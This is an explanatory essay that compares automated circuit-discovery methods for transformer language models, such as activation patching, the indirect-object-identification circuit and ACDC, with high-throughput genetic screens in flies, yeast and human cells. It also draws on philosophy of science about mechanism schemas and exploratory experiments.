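# Automated circuit discovery compared with high-throughput screens in biology

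## Circuits, screens and mechanism schemas

Automated circuit discovery methods search a trained neural network for the parts that produce a particular behaviour. Researchers call these parts and the connections between them a circuit. They found the early circuits by hand. They picked a behaviour, guessed which part of the network was responsible, tested the guess and worked backwards from there. Since 2023, algorithms have done much of that search by scoring thousands of connections and returning the ones that matter by some numerical standard.

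Biology went through a similar change when laboratories moved from studying one gene at a time to running screens, which are experiments that disable many or all of an organism's genes and record which losses make a difference. A screen covers far more genes than a single investigator could, but it produces only a list of genes, which does not explain how anything works. Automated circuit discovery may likewise provide more coverage but less general understanding. Judging whether it does requires some vocabulary from both fields and an idea from the philosophy of science about what a general description of a mechanism looks like.

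### A network as a graph

Current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. A final step turns these scores into probabilities. For each token position, the network keeps a long vector of numbers called the residual stream. This vector starts as an encoding of the token and its position in the text. Each layer reads the vector and adds the result of its computation to it.

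Layers are either attention layers, which move information from one token position to another, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which process information within each position. An attention layer consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. Each head computes a query vector at the position it writes to, and a key vector and a value vector at each position it can read from. The better a position's key matches the query, the more of that position's value the head copies across. If x is the stream entering attention layer i, and h<sub>i,j</sub>(x) is the output of head j in that layer, the stream leaving it is x + Σ<sub>j</sub> h<sub>i,j</sub>(x). GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers still use as a test bed, has 12 attention layers with 12 heads each.

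Since layers only add to the stream, a head in the tenth layer can read what a head in the second layer wrote. This makes it natural to draw the network as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge from each component to any later one that reads its output. A circuit is a small subgraph that reproduces most of the network's performance on one behaviour. The researcher chooses how fine the components are. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, list several options: whole heads and MLP layers, the separate queries, keys and values of each head, individual neurons, or a separate node for every token position. One of their graphs of GPT-2 small has 32,000 edges, which is a lot to test by hand.

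### Activation patching

Researchers usually test whether a component matters by activation patching, which takes three runs of the network. They first run it on a clean prompt, which brings out the behaviour, and store the activation (the numerical output) of every component. They then run it on a corrupted prompt, which is similar but lacks the information that the behaviour depends on. In the third run, they use one of the two prompts but replace a single component's activation with its stored value from the other, let the rest of the computation proceed and measure how much the output changes.

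*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the direction of the swap determines what the test shows. Putting a corrupted value into a clean run tests whether the behaviour needs the component, while putting a clean value into a corrupted run tests whether the component is enough to restore it.

Researchers disagree about what should replace the original activation. Zero is the simplest choice, but Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, got noisy results from it, perhaps because later components rely on the average activation as a constant offset. To knock out a component, they substituted its average activation. Conmy and colleagues prefer an actual activation from another input, arguing that zeros and averages both push the network into states it would never reach by itself. The choice can change which circuit a search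 returns for the same model and task.

### A circuit built by hand

Wang and colleagues also built the circuit that most later work uses as its reference, for a task called indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the network should continue with "Mary", the name that is not the subject of the last clause. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the gap averaged 3.56. They measured this gap, the logit difference, while patching. For corrupted prompts, they kept the sentence but replaced the names with three unrelated ones, so that no name was the obvious answer.

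The researchers started at the output and worked backwards. To separate a head's direct effect from its effect through other heads, they patched only chosen paths out of it, a refinement they call path patching. Only a few heads in the last layers had much direct effect on the logits. Three of these raised the score of the right name, and they attended strongly to "Mary". The researchers guessed that these heads copy whatever name they attend to. To test this separately, they simulated a head attending perfectly to a name and checked whether that name was among the five highest logits. It was more than 95% of the time for these three heads, against less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called the three heads name mover heads.

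Path patching into the name movers' queries identified four heads in earlier layers that help direct their attention to "Mary" rather than "John". Patching these heads shifted the name movers' attention back towards the first "John", so the researchers named the four "S-inhibition heads", where S stands for subject. These heads attend mainly to the second "John" and pass on some information about the name itself, but more about the position where it first occurred.

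That position arrives by two routes. In one, duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" directly to the first. The other uses induction heads, which earlier work had described. When a token repeats, these heads attend to whatever followed it the first time, relying on previous token heads to record at each position what came just before. Induction heads predicted the next token in the earlier work, but here their output serves as a pointer, and Wang and colleagues did not work out how.

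The last two of the seven classes are negative name mover heads, which lower the correct name's score, possibly as a hedge against confident mistakes, and backup name mover heads, which take over if the regular name movers are knocked out. The whole circuit has 26 heads. When the researchers replaced the outputs of all other attention heads with averages, leaving the MLP layers in place, the circuit kept 87% of the full network's logit difference. This is a measure of its faithfulness, which is how closely a circuit on its own reproduces the full network's behaviour. The researchers could not explain the attention patterns of the S-inhibition heads.

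This is ordinary hypothesis-driven work. The researchers used patching to identify a head, proposed a function for it, and designed an experiment to test that function. By the end, they could describe the model's procedure in words: find the name that occurs twice, suppress it, and copy the other one.

### Mechanisms and their schemas

That last sentence differs in kind from a list of 26 heads, because it is what philosophers of biology would call a description of a mechanism. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from starting conditions to finishing conditions. Entities are the things involved, and activities are what they do. When one nerve cell signals to another, it releases neurotransmitter molecules, which diffuse across the gap, bind to receptors and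 depolarise the second cell. The activities explain how each step leads to the next, so someone who knows all the entities but not the activity that links two of them still has a gap in the explanation.

Scientists usually want to describe a type of mechanism, not just one instance. For this the same authors introduce the mechanism schema, an abstract description that can be filled in with the details of particular cases. Their example is "DNA → RNA → protein", which a biologist can fill in for any given protein with the actual DNA sequence, the matching RNA and the particular amino acids. This schema was textbook knowledge by about 1970. Darden (2002), in *Strategies for Discovering Mechanisms*, writes that a schema has placeholders, which researchers may fill bit by bit as evidence comes in. An empty placeholder is also useful, because it shows people what to look for.

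A schema can be abstract without applying widely. DNA → RNA → protein covers most protein synthesis in most species. Some RNA viruses go straight from RNA to protein, and in some retroviruses the order is RNA → DNA → RNA → protein. These viral schemas apply to far fewer cases, but Machamer and colleagues point out that they contain just as little detail as the standard one.

The three-step procedure for IOI fits this description well, although Wang and colleagues call it an algorithm. It has placeholders for components that detect a repeat, suppress the repeated name and copy a name. GPT-2 small fills the first with both duplicate token heads and induction heads, so different parts can fit the same schema. The researchers also used the schema to predict that repeating both names should cause errors if the network finds the answer by looking for a repeated name. When they added a sentence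 that mentioned Mary a second time, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. With a control sentence that mentioned John again instead, the rate was 0.4%. The researchers concede that a person could have thought of such examples without knowing the circuit.

The schema was abstract enough from the start, but the 2022 work could not settle whether it held beyond one small network. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next model up in size, the same researchers again found a few heads that directly influenced the output, though not all of them attended to the two names.

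### Comparisons with biology so far

Interpretability researchers already borrow from the life sciences. Wang and colleagues compare their study of one task in one network to the use of model organisms, species that biologists study closely in the hope that the findings carry over to others. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) take the analogy much further in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They compare training to evolution, since both are simple processes that produce intricate results. They liken their tools to a microscope, their maps of connections to a wiring diagram of the brain, and their case studies to the descriptive science that preceded many conceptual advances in biology. The units in their maps are features, learned patterns of activity that often match a concept people can name. They compare features to cells but warn against taking this literally, because features,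 unlike cells, have no firm definition.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) bases a research programme on the comparison with evolution, in which a theory of training would explain the mechanisms inside networks as evolution explains organisms. Makou and colleagues borrow two narrower terms from biology to describe what automated searches return. Degeneracy means that structurally different parts can do the same job. Spandrels are features that arise as by-products and only look designed for a purpose, a term that the biologists Gould and Lewontin took from the architecture of San Marco in Venice. Makou and colleagues apply it to edges that an algorithm happens to keep. *Optimization principles, revisited* (2026) criticises the image, arguing that the spandrels of San Marco hold up the dome, which few other shapes would do, and so are a good solution to a problem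 that Gould and Lewontin were not considering. It seems that researchers have to know which problems a structure solves before they can call any part of it a by-product.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, hold that interpretability researchers seek mechanistic explanations in the sense of Machamer and colleagues. They suggest that philosophers' work on how scientists discover mechanisms could inspire new methods by analogy with other fields. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe researchers as naturalists studying a complex system, except that they can read every number in the network exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and intervene wherever they like, which no biologist can do with a cell.

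None of these works compares the steps of a circuit search with those of a genetic screen. The comparison is this report's own interpretation.

### The steps of a screen

A screen begins with a library, the collection of parts to test. *Towards automated high-throughput screening of C. elegans on agar* (2010) describes a kind of high-throughput screen in which the library is every gene of a model organism, here a small worm. The laboratory silences each gene separately with RNA interference, which blocks the gene's RNA messages. Each test has its own well, a few millimetres wide, on a plate of 96 or 384 wells. Robots fill the wells, and an automated microscope photographs the results. Screens of this type test at least around 10,000 genes or chemical compounds and can test millions.

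The experimenter then has to decide what to measure. Biologists call the measured trait a phenotype; readout is the more general word. *How to understand the cell by breaking it*, a 2009 review of gene perturbation screens, separates screens with a simple readout from those that record many features of the cell at once. Screens with a simple readout can pick out candidate genes across a whole genome and are often a first step before follow-up work. A gene is a hit if its loss moves the readout past a set threshold.

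| Step | Genetic screen | Circuit search |
|---|---|---|
| Library of parts | All genes, or a chosen set | All components or edges, at a chosen level of detail |
| Perturbation | Silence or disable a gene | Replace an activation with its value on a corrupted prompt |
| Readout | A phenotype, such as the look of a cell or worm | A score on the output, such as the logit difference |
| Hit call | The change in phenotype passes a threshold | The change in score passes a threshold |
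| Follow-up | Work out what each hit does and which pathway it belongs to | Propose and test a function for each component |

The right-hand column largely follows the workflow that Conmy and colleagues extracted from earlier hand-built circuits. Researchers choose a behaviour, a set of prompts and a metric, and decide how finely to divide the network. Then they patch repeatedly and discard whatever doesn't matter. Their algorithm, ACDC, automates only the patching. People still choose the behaviour and the units beforehand and work out the functions afterwards.

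The readout deserves particular scrutiny in both fields because it can miss real effects. Most genetic screens in worms depend on differences that a person can see, and *Digging Deeper* (2019) notes that they therefore tend to miss mutations with weak or subtle effects, some of which automated imaging has since recovered. The logit difference also misses some effects. For example, a head might raise the scores of "Mary" and "John" equally, perhaps because it detects that a name should come next. The network may well need this head to produce a sensible sentence, but patching it would not change the difference between the two names' scores, so a search with this readout would not count it as a hit. Measured accuracy also depends on the metric. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts the accuracy of GPT-2 small on IOI at about 80%, well below the earlier figure of 99.3%. The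 prompts differ, but much of the gap probably arises because the earlier figure only required the right name to score higher than the other name, not higher than every other word in the vocabulary.

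## How biology moved from testing single genes to surveying all of them

Biologists surveyed genes systematically before they had machines to do it. In the 1970s, Christiane Nüsslein-Volhard and Eric Wieschaus wanted to know which genes direct the development of a fruit fly (Drosophila) egg into a segmented larva. In his Nobel lecture, *From Molecular Patterns to Morphogenesis*, Wieschaus (1995) recalled that the task looked formidable because an embryo seemed to contain between 10,000 and 50,000 different RNAs, gene cloning was in its infancy, and nobody had an obvious way to pick out the genes that mattered.

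### Fly embryos under a microscope

Two earlier findings made a survey feasible. Only about 5,000 fly genes seemed essential for survival in the laboratory, which limited the number of genes to search for. A fly also needs only one working copy of most genes, so healthy parents can carry a lethal mutation and pass it on.

The team treated chromosomes with a chemical that causes random mutations and founded each line of flies from a single treated chromosome. After two generations of inbreeding, some embryos had no working copy of the damaged gene. If about a quarter or more of a line's eggs failed to hatch, the team examined the dead embryos' cuticle under a microscope. The cuticle is the larva's outer covering, and its hairs and tiny teeth form a pattern that repeats from segment to segment. The team then crossed mutants with similar defects. If the offspring developed normally, the two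 mutations were in different genes, because each parent must have supplied the working copy that the other lacked.

With two colleagues, they established 26,978 lines in about a year. The lines carried 18,136 lethal mutations. Of these, 4,332 killed the embryo, and 580 of those also caused visible defects, which were traced to just 139 genes.

Three papers from 1984 with the main title *Mutations affecting the pattern of the larval cuticle in Drosophila melanogaster* give the number of genes found on each chromosome. Nüsslein-Volhard, Wieschaus and Kluding (1984) traced 272 mutants on the second chromosome to 61 genes. Jürgens, Wieschaus and colleagues (1984) found 45 genes on the third. Wieschaus, Nüsslein-Volhard and Jürgens (1984) found 33 on the X chromosome, if each of the 13 mutations they could not assign to a group counts as a separate gene.

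Random mutation can always miss a gene, so the team had to estimate how many they had missed. Repeated mutations in the same genes suggested that the number was small. On the second chromosome, 48 of the 61 genes had at least two independent mutations, averaging 5.4 each. If all genes were equally easy to mutate, the number of mutations per gene would follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of about 4.4, and the share of genes with none would be e<sup>−4.4</sup>, or roughly 1%, which is less than one gene. However, the same distribution predicts only about three genes with a single mutation, and the team found 13. Some genes are evidently harder to mutate than others, so the screen probably missed more than 1%. Nüsslein-Volhard and colleagues claimed only to have found the majority.

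Wieschaus considered the small total an important result because it meant people could study each gene in some detail. He said the greatest insights came from grouping genes that affected the same process. In *Mutations affecting segment number and polarity in Drosophila* (1980), he and Nüsslein-Volhard described 15 genes whose loss alters the larva's segments. Some mutants lack one large continuous stretch of the pattern, some lack a piece in every second segment, and others have a defect in every segment. The researchers had to compare mutants to infer that the embryo organises its segments on three scales: the whole egg, a unit two segments long and the single segment.

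The team discovered some of the survey's gaps only later. A mother fly loads her eggs with many RNAs and proteins, so an embryo can develop without its own copy of a gene if its mother has already supplied the product. The screen missed all such genes. It also missed some genes that the embryo must use itself. When other laboratories blocked all new RNA production in early embryos, development went wrong an hour earlier than in any of the 139 mutants. To find the cause, Wieschaus's laboratory removed whole regions of chromosomes and watched the early embryos directly. It found seven regions that together accounted for the difference. By 1995, researchers had cloned genes from three of these regions, and all three encode proteins associated with the cell's internal skeleton. Most of the 75 genes cloned from the original screen instead encode signals, their receptors, or proteins that switch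 other genes on or off.

The 1984 papers claimed to have found most of the relevant genes. They were probably right, but only about genes whose loss shows in the finished cuticle. Examining the cuticle was more likely to reveal genes that determine what cells become than genes that give cells their shape.

### Deleting every yeast gene

Once they had a complete genome sequence, yeast geneticists no longer had to rely on chance. In 2002, Giaever, Chu and colleagues described a collection of yeast strains, each missing one known gene, in *Functional profiling of the Saccharomyces cerevisiae genome*. They had deleted 5,916 genes, 96.5% of those they attempted. Of these, 1,105 were essential for growth on a rich glucose medium, and biologists had already known this about only 57% of them.

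The team replaced each deleted gene with a piece of DNA containing two 20-letter sequences that identify the strain like a bar code. They could then grow thousands of strains together in one culture, extract the DNA at intervals and measure how much of each bar code remained. The more important the missing gene for growth, the faster its strain's bar codes dwindle, so a single experiment ranks all the non-essential genes by how much they contribute to growth.

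The researchers did this under six well-studied conditions and still found genes that had not been linked to them. Galactose use is one of the best-understood pathways in yeast, yet they identified ten genes that nobody had known it required. In high salt, 47 of the 62 sensitive strains implicated genes that two earlier genome-wide searches had not connected with salt.

But the collection was not quite complete. It has no strains for the genes encoding yeast's main sodium pumps, which would be obvious candidates in a salt experiment, because these genes are near-duplicates of one another and the automated design process could not find unique sequences for targeting them. Deleting one gene can also disrupt another, so a hit may be credited to the wrong gene. One apparent hit in media with a high concentration of dissolved substances probably occurred because the deleted stretch overlaps a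 neighbouring gene that yeast is known to need in those conditions.

### Intervening and measuring

Giaever and colleagues also compared their screen with an omics experiment, which is also genome-wide. Omics measures all molecules of one kind in a sample, such as all its RNA transcripts or all its proteins. It records what cells are doing under certain conditions and, unlike a screen, disables no genes. Because both methods cover the whole genome, they are easily mistaken for two ways of finding the same genes.

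In four of the conditions tested, few of the genes that yeast made more RNA from were also needed for optimal growth. The researchers had expected the two groups to overlap, because if yeast makes more RNA from a gene when it is short of glucose or under stress, it presumably needs that gene to cope. Using published RNA measurements, they found that yeast needed less than 7% of the genes with raised RNA levels in galactose, 3.0% in alkaline medium, 0.88% in high salt and 0.34% in sorbitol, a sugar alcohol. Many of the genes that yeast did need showed no significant change in RNA.

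The first mismatch surprised the researchers. They suggested that stressed yeast may switch on many genes when only a few are essential for adapting, or that duplicate genes may compensate for the deleted one. If duplicates do compensate, some of the genes with raised RNA contribute to adapting, but a screen that deletes one gene at a time cannot detect their contribution. The second mismatch is easier to explain, because a cell can regulate a protein without changing the amount of its RNA.

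Researchers face the same choice with neural networks. Recording which components are active on a prompt is a measurement, like an RNA profile, while activation patching is an intervention, like deleting a gene. The yeast figures are a good reason not to assume that a highly active component matters to the output.

### A screen with an omics readout

For years, biologists had to choose between scale and detail. Genome-wide screens of pooled human cells usually measured only a simple outcome, such as growth or death, while experiments with richer readouts covered at most a few hundred chosen genes. *A genome-wide atlas of human cell morphology*, published in 2025, describes this tradeoff and names the method Perturb-seq as a notable exception.

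Replogle, Saunders and colleagues (2022) were the first to apply Perturb-seq to a whole genome, in *Mapping information-rich genotype-phenotype landscapes with genome-scale Perturb-seq*. They used CRISPR interference, in which a short guide RNA leads a disabled DNA-cutting protein to a chosen gene, where it represses transcription. They used viruses to deliver the guides to a large pool of cells, then sequenced the RNA in each cell separately to identify which gene the guide had targeted and measure how active all the other genes were. Their main experiment targeted all 9,866 genes expressed in a line of human leukaemia cells. With two further screens, one in a different cell line, it yielded more than 2.5 million usable cells, with a median of more than 100 per perturbation.

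When each cell yields thousands of numbers, it is less clear what should count as a hit. The researchers tested whether the cells with each perturbation could have come from the same population as control cells, whose guides targeted no gene. In the leukaemia line, 2,987 of 9,608 perturbations (31.1%) differed from the controls. Eleven of 585 sets of control cells (1.9%) also did, which suggests that chance could account for up to about 180 of the 2,987. The researchers still think 31% is an underestimate, because some guides barely repressed their gene.

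Repressing 771 of the genes changed the cells' RNA but had a negligible effect on growth, so measuring growth alone would have missed these changes. The RNA measurements also allowed the researchers to group genes by the kind of change that repressing them causes. They compared the average RNA profiles of the 1,973 perturbations with the strongest effects and found 64 clusters. Genes whose proteins belong to the same complex had similar profiles, with a median correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.10 for all pairs. Doubling the number of genes in a screen roughly quadruples the number of pairs to compare.

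The researchers used these groupings to predict what poorly understood genes do. Ten such genes resembled genes involved in making ribosomes, the cell's protein factories. When the researchers repressed each of the ten and measured ribosomal RNA, they found substantial defects for nine. Another poorly understood gene, *C7orf26*, clustered with the genes for three of the 14 known core subunits of Integrator, a large complex that helps process RNA. The researchers purified the four proteins as a stable complex and concluded that C7orf26 was a subunit that earlier work had missed.

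The groupings only partly carried over from one type of cell to another. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the two screens in leukaemia cells scored 0.82 against each other, but leukaemia cells and the second line scored only 0.37. The second line also carried an improved version of the repressor, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, a nearly complete map of gene function in one kind of cell seems to be a poor guide to the details in another.

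### Why wide instruments favour exploration

None of these surveys started from a hypothesis about a particular gene. In *Exploratory Experiments*, Franklin (2005) argues that biologists adopted this approach largely because new instruments made it efficient. She compares two studies of how yeast cells regulate their genes as they grow and divide.

In the early 1980s, Lynna Hereford's group studied histones, the proteins that DNA winds around. They knew that histone levels vary over the cell cycle and wanted to know whether the cell varies the amount of histone RNA or only the rate at which it turns that RNA into protein. They measured histone RNA every few minutes with a Northern blot, a technique that measures one kind of RNA at a time and can take more than a day. The RNA levels changed greatly, which supported the first explanation. Over two decades, experiments like this identified about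 100 genes whose activity varies with the cell cycle.

In 1998, Paul Spellman and colleagues ran a similar experiment with DNA microarrays, glass slides with a spot for every yeast gene. They collected about 400,000 measurements and found about 800 genes whose activity varies over the cell cycle. They wanted a catalogue of such genes rather than a test of any particular one, and they put their data online so that other laboratories could look for patterns in it.

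Franklin calls the Northern blot a narrow instrument and the microarray a wide one, meaning that the microarray measures many features of a system at once. With a narrow instrument, success depends mostly on choosing what to measure. If 800 of roughly 6,000 yeast genes vary with the cell cycle, a biologist who picks one gene at random has about a one in eight chance of finding one that varies. A good hypothesis improves those odds and may save weeks of blots, but it saves almost no work with a microarray, which measures every gene anyway. Franklin suggests that efficiency may be a better explanation than any logic of confirmation or falsification for why scientists have so often started from hypotheses.

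She admits that her argument is informal, and it depends on measuring success by how quickly an experiment finds "difference-makers", factors that change the outcome being measured. By this standard, a survey that finds 800 genes beats a study that finds one, even if the study of one gene explains much more about how the cell controls that gene.

Her wide instruments also measure widely, which is different from perturbing widely:

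| Experiment | What the researchers perturbed | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly embryos, 1980 and 1984 | Genes at random, in 26,978 lines | Death of the embryo, then defects in the cuticle | 139 genes |
| Cell-cycle microarrays, 1998 | No individual genes | RNA from nearly all genes | About 800 genes that vary |
| Yeast deletions, 2002 | 5,916 genes, one per strain | Growth of each strain | 1,105 essential genes |
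| Perturb-seq, 2022 (main screen) | 9,866 genes, one per cell | RNA from all active genes in each cell | 2,987 perturbations with a detectable effect |

Spellman's list shows which genes vary with the cell cycle but not which ones the cycle needs. Only experiments that perturb genes can show that, so Franklin's argument supports screens most directly when the instrument lets researchers test many perturbations at once, as bar codes did for yeast. The fly geneticists had no instrument that could measure many genes or test many perturbations at once. They made exploration practical by starting with an easy test, whether the eggs hatched, and used the microscope only on the lines that failed it.

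### The theory behind an exploratory experiment

Exploring without a hypothesis about a particular gene still requires considerable theory. Franklin distinguishes local theory, which concerns the specific objects under study, from background theory, which researchers use to judge what sorts of things could be causes at all. Hereford's group had both. Spellman's group had no local theory, but they knew the phases of the cell cycle and that cells pass through them by changing which genes are active. Without such knowledge, exploration is mostly a waste of time. Franklin recalls a remark attributed to the physicist George Darwin that one should occasionally try something crazy, such as blowing a trumpet at the tulips every morning. With no background theory to suggest that the sound might affect tulips, even a wide instrument would not have made that experiment worthwhile.

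The fly screen relied just as heavily on background theory. Nüsslein-Volhard and Wieschaus expected that losing a gene with a specific role in forming the body's pattern would damage certain regions and leave the rest of the embryo normal. They used that assumption to choose which mutants to keep and to infer each gene's role from which parts were missing.

Elliott (2007), in *Varieties of Exploratory Experimentation in Nanotoxicology*, shows that exploratory experiments differ in their aim, in the role of theory and in how researchers vary the conditions. The aim may be to find regularities, develop a technique or resolve an anomaly. Theory may be almost absent, may supply the background as it did for Spellman, or may be what researchers suspect is wrong. His own case, the study of whether tiny particles are poisonous, includes such a suspicion. Toxicologists normally expect harm to rise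 with the mass of a substance, but with nanoparticles the surface area may matter more, so researchers have to vary many properties to find out which ones predict harm. Maureen O'Malley's essay in the same journal issue, on sequencing DNA taken directly from the environment, adds an example of high-throughput methods succeeding.

Elliott also argues that experiments can be exploratory even when researchers plan them carefully and know what effect they are looking for, as toxicologists do. He says that even the classic exploratory experiments on electricity sometimes had a fairly definite target, but the experimenters did not know when and how the effect would occur. The same question about whether planned work is exploratory arises for genetic screens and circuit searches. Circuit searches seem to fit Elliott's description, because researchers who use ACDC choose a behaviour and a metric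 in advance but do not have to guess which edges matter.

### Hypotheses first or data first

Biologists disagreed about whether this was progress. In 2010, ten years after the first drafts of the human genome, *Nature* published opinion pieces by two cancer researchers. One of them, Robert Weinberg, argued for putting hypotheses first. His students could gather some kinds of data 1,000 or even 10,000 times faster than he could 40 years earlier, but he thought cancer biology had little to show for it. Sequencing whole tumour genomes had revealed several new cancer genes and provided a general measure of how unstable such genomes are, but researchers still did not agree on how many mutations it takes to make a tumour. He was just as critical of the huge wiring diagrams of signals within cells, sometimes called "hairballs", which he found attractive but of little help in explaining why cells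 behave as they do.

Much of his case was about money. He asked whether a systems-wide project was worth the loss of 20 or 30 small ones, and he feared that young scientists would leave fields where small laboratories could not get funding. He conceded that the cost of each insight would probably fall as the technology got cheaper.

Todd Golub replied in the companion piece, "Data first", that large, unbiased surveys of cancer genomes had led to advances that researchers working from hypotheses would not have predicted. The yeast results support this general point. Nearly half of the essential genes were new to biologists even though yeast was among the best-studied organisms, and researchers testing hypotheses about familiar genes would probably not have found them quickly.

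The two positions were closer than the headlines suggest. Weinberg praised genome-wide experiments that used RNA interference to silence large numbers of genes and find those behind cancer. He called this approach "remarkably productive", though false hits later became a problem for such screens. He liked that researchers had clear expectations about the phenotype they were looking for, even if they did not know which genes would produce it. He therefore objected mainly to omics and the diagrams built from it, and much less to screens.

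Sydney Brenner, who had established the worm *C. elegans* as a laboratory animal, made a different complaint the same year. *Theory, data, it's all good* (White, 2012) reproduces the passage in which he mocked "low input, high throughput, no output" biology. In the same passage he urged biologists to welcome everything modern technology had to offer, although people quote the phrase as an attack on big experiments. He thought biology lacked a unifying theory that could turn its data into knowledge, and that starting each experiment from a hypothesis would not provide one.

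### Surveys as a way to eliminate hypotheses

In *Big Data Biology* (2015), the philosopher Emanuele Ratti tried to reconcile the two camps by arguing that data-driven research fits the strategies that philosophers such as Machamer, Darden and Craver had described for discovering mechanisms. Some biologists had claimed that it was a new method that did not fit them. Some data-driven studies begin with a large set of hypotheses about a mechanism, eliminate most of them and rank the rest, so that researchers know which to develop and test. Others are exploratory and supply generalisations that help with the ranking.

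The fly screen fits this account well. The researchers began with the hypothesis, for each of about 5,000 essential genes, that it might help to form the embryo's pattern. They never wrote these hypotheses out, but they tested them in bulk with the mutated lines and were left with 139. The yeast bar codes let researchers rank genes directly. The Perturb-seq clusters are closer to Ratti's exploratory studies, since researchers drew from them the generalisation that genes with similar profiles tend to work together, then used it to choose ten candidates for ribosome tests.

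If Ratti is right, "hypotheses first" and "data first" research both involve hypotheses, so they are not rival methods. They differ mainly in whether researchers narrow the hypotheses down by thinking beforehand or by testing them all. This explains how Weinberg could defend hypotheses and still admire RNA-interference screens. It does not settle his dispute with Golub over funding, which depends on how much each approach costs and discovers.

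Elimination also works only if the right answer is among the candidates and the readout can detect it. The yeast screen could not identify sodium pumps that were missing from its collection, and the fly screen ruled out genes for cell shape because losing them did not visibly change the cuticle. In both cases, the remaining candidates could be mistaken for a complete list.

Brenner's complaint is the hardest to answer with Ratti's account. A screen mostly eliminates hypotheses of the form "this gene matters for that trait". Describing a mechanism also requires explaining what the parts do and how one step leads to the next, and ranking genes does not provide this. In the Integrator result, for example, Perturb-seq put C7orf26 with the right partners, and the purified complex confirmed the match. But when Replogle and colleagues compared which genes changed after the loss of each part of Integrator,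 they could not tell what C7orf26 does. Losing it did not substantially disrupt splicing, an RNA-processing step that was impaired when they repressed the other parts.

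## How the circuit-finding algorithms work as screens

The yeast geneticists could delete genes one by one because they had a complete list of them, but nobody had a complete list of which proteins act on which. Researchers who study a transformer start with both lists. The architecture fixes every component and every edge, so they can count the edges before running the network. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) gives a total of 32,491 for GPT-2 small. Each of the 144 attention heads has three inputs, for its queries, keys and values. Each of the 12 MLP layers has one, and so does the final output. Each input receives the initial encoding of the text and the output of every earlier component, which makes 31,320 edges into heads, 1,014 into MLP layers and 157 into the output.

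The hard part is finding which of these edges matter for a given behaviour. ACDC, edge attribution patching and attribution graphs use such different methods that they correspond to different kinds of biological experiment.

### Cutting a single edge

Since each component's input is a sum of earlier outputs, researchers can cut one edge by changing one term of the sum. If the edge runs from component u to component v, they give v the value that u produced on the corrupted prompt, while everything else that reads u still receives its current output. Hanna and colleagues write the rule for a whole circuit as

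input to v = Σ<sub>u</sub> [ i<sub>uv</sub> z<sub>u</sub> + (1 − i<sub>uv</sub>) z′<sub>u</sub> ]

Here z<sub>u</sub> is the output of u in the current run, z′<sub>u</sub> is its output on the corrupted prompt, and i<sub>uv</sub> is 1 if the edge belongs to the circuit and 0 otherwise. The network runs normally on the clean prompt when every i is 1, and behaves as it does on the corrupted prompt when every i is 0. When only some edges are in the circuit, z<sub>u</sub> may differ from its normal value, because cutting edges earlier in the network can change u's input.

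Deleting a gene is cruder than removing a single edge from a model's computational graph, since the cell loses everything the gene's product does. A closer biological counterpart would be a mutation that stops a protein from binding one partner but leaves its other contacts intact.

### ACDC as a knockout screen

To run ACDC, researchers supply the graph, a set of prompts, a corrupted version of each prompt and a threshold τ. The algorithm stores the activations from the corrupted prompts and then works backwards from the output, much as Wang and colleagues did by hand:

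1. Take the output node and temporarily remove one of the edges into it.
2. Run the network with corrupted values on every removed edge.
3. Measure how far its predictions now are from those of the full network.
4. If the distance has grown by less than τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise put it back.
5. Repeat for the other edges into that node, then move to the next node back.

Conmy and colleagues measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the full network gives each possible next token y the probability P(y) and the cut-down network gives it Q(y), the divergence is

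D(P‖Q) = Σ<sub>y</sub> P(y) log [ P(y) / Q(y) ]

The KL divergence D is zero when the full network and the subgraph make identical predictions, and positive otherwise. ACDC averages it over all the prompts. The algorithm removes an edge e if doing so raises this average by less than a threshold τ, which means D(G‖H without e) − D(G‖H) < τ, where G is the full network and H is the current subgraph.

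Suppose τ is 0.01 and the current subgraph diverges from the full network by 0.020. Removing the next edge raises the divergence to 0.024, an increase smaller than τ, so ACDC leaves that edge out. Removing the edge after that raises the divergence to 0.060, an increase larger than τ, so ACDC puts that edge back. The hits are the edges that remain at the end. On a task where GPT-2 small has to finish a sentence such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 edges.

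The KL divergence is a broader readout than the logit difference. It can detect a head that raises the scores of both names equally, because removing that head can shift probability to other words.

The threshold τ limits how far each removal may move the subgraph's predictions from the full network's, but it doesn't limit the total. Thousands of removals can each stay below τ while the subgraph drifts a long way from the full network. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe ACDC as keeping the readout within a tolerance of its value in the full model. That rule would cap the total, but the original algorithm compares each candidate only with the current subgraph. The original algorithm also always removes an edge if doing so brings the predictions closer to the full network's.

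ACDC tests each edge once, and each test takes a forward pass, which is one run of the network from input to output. GPT-2 small therefore needs up to 32,491 passes for every prompt. The number of passes grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes, not exponentially, as *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) states. Compute is still a serious problem for larger models, which need more passes and more compute for each pass.

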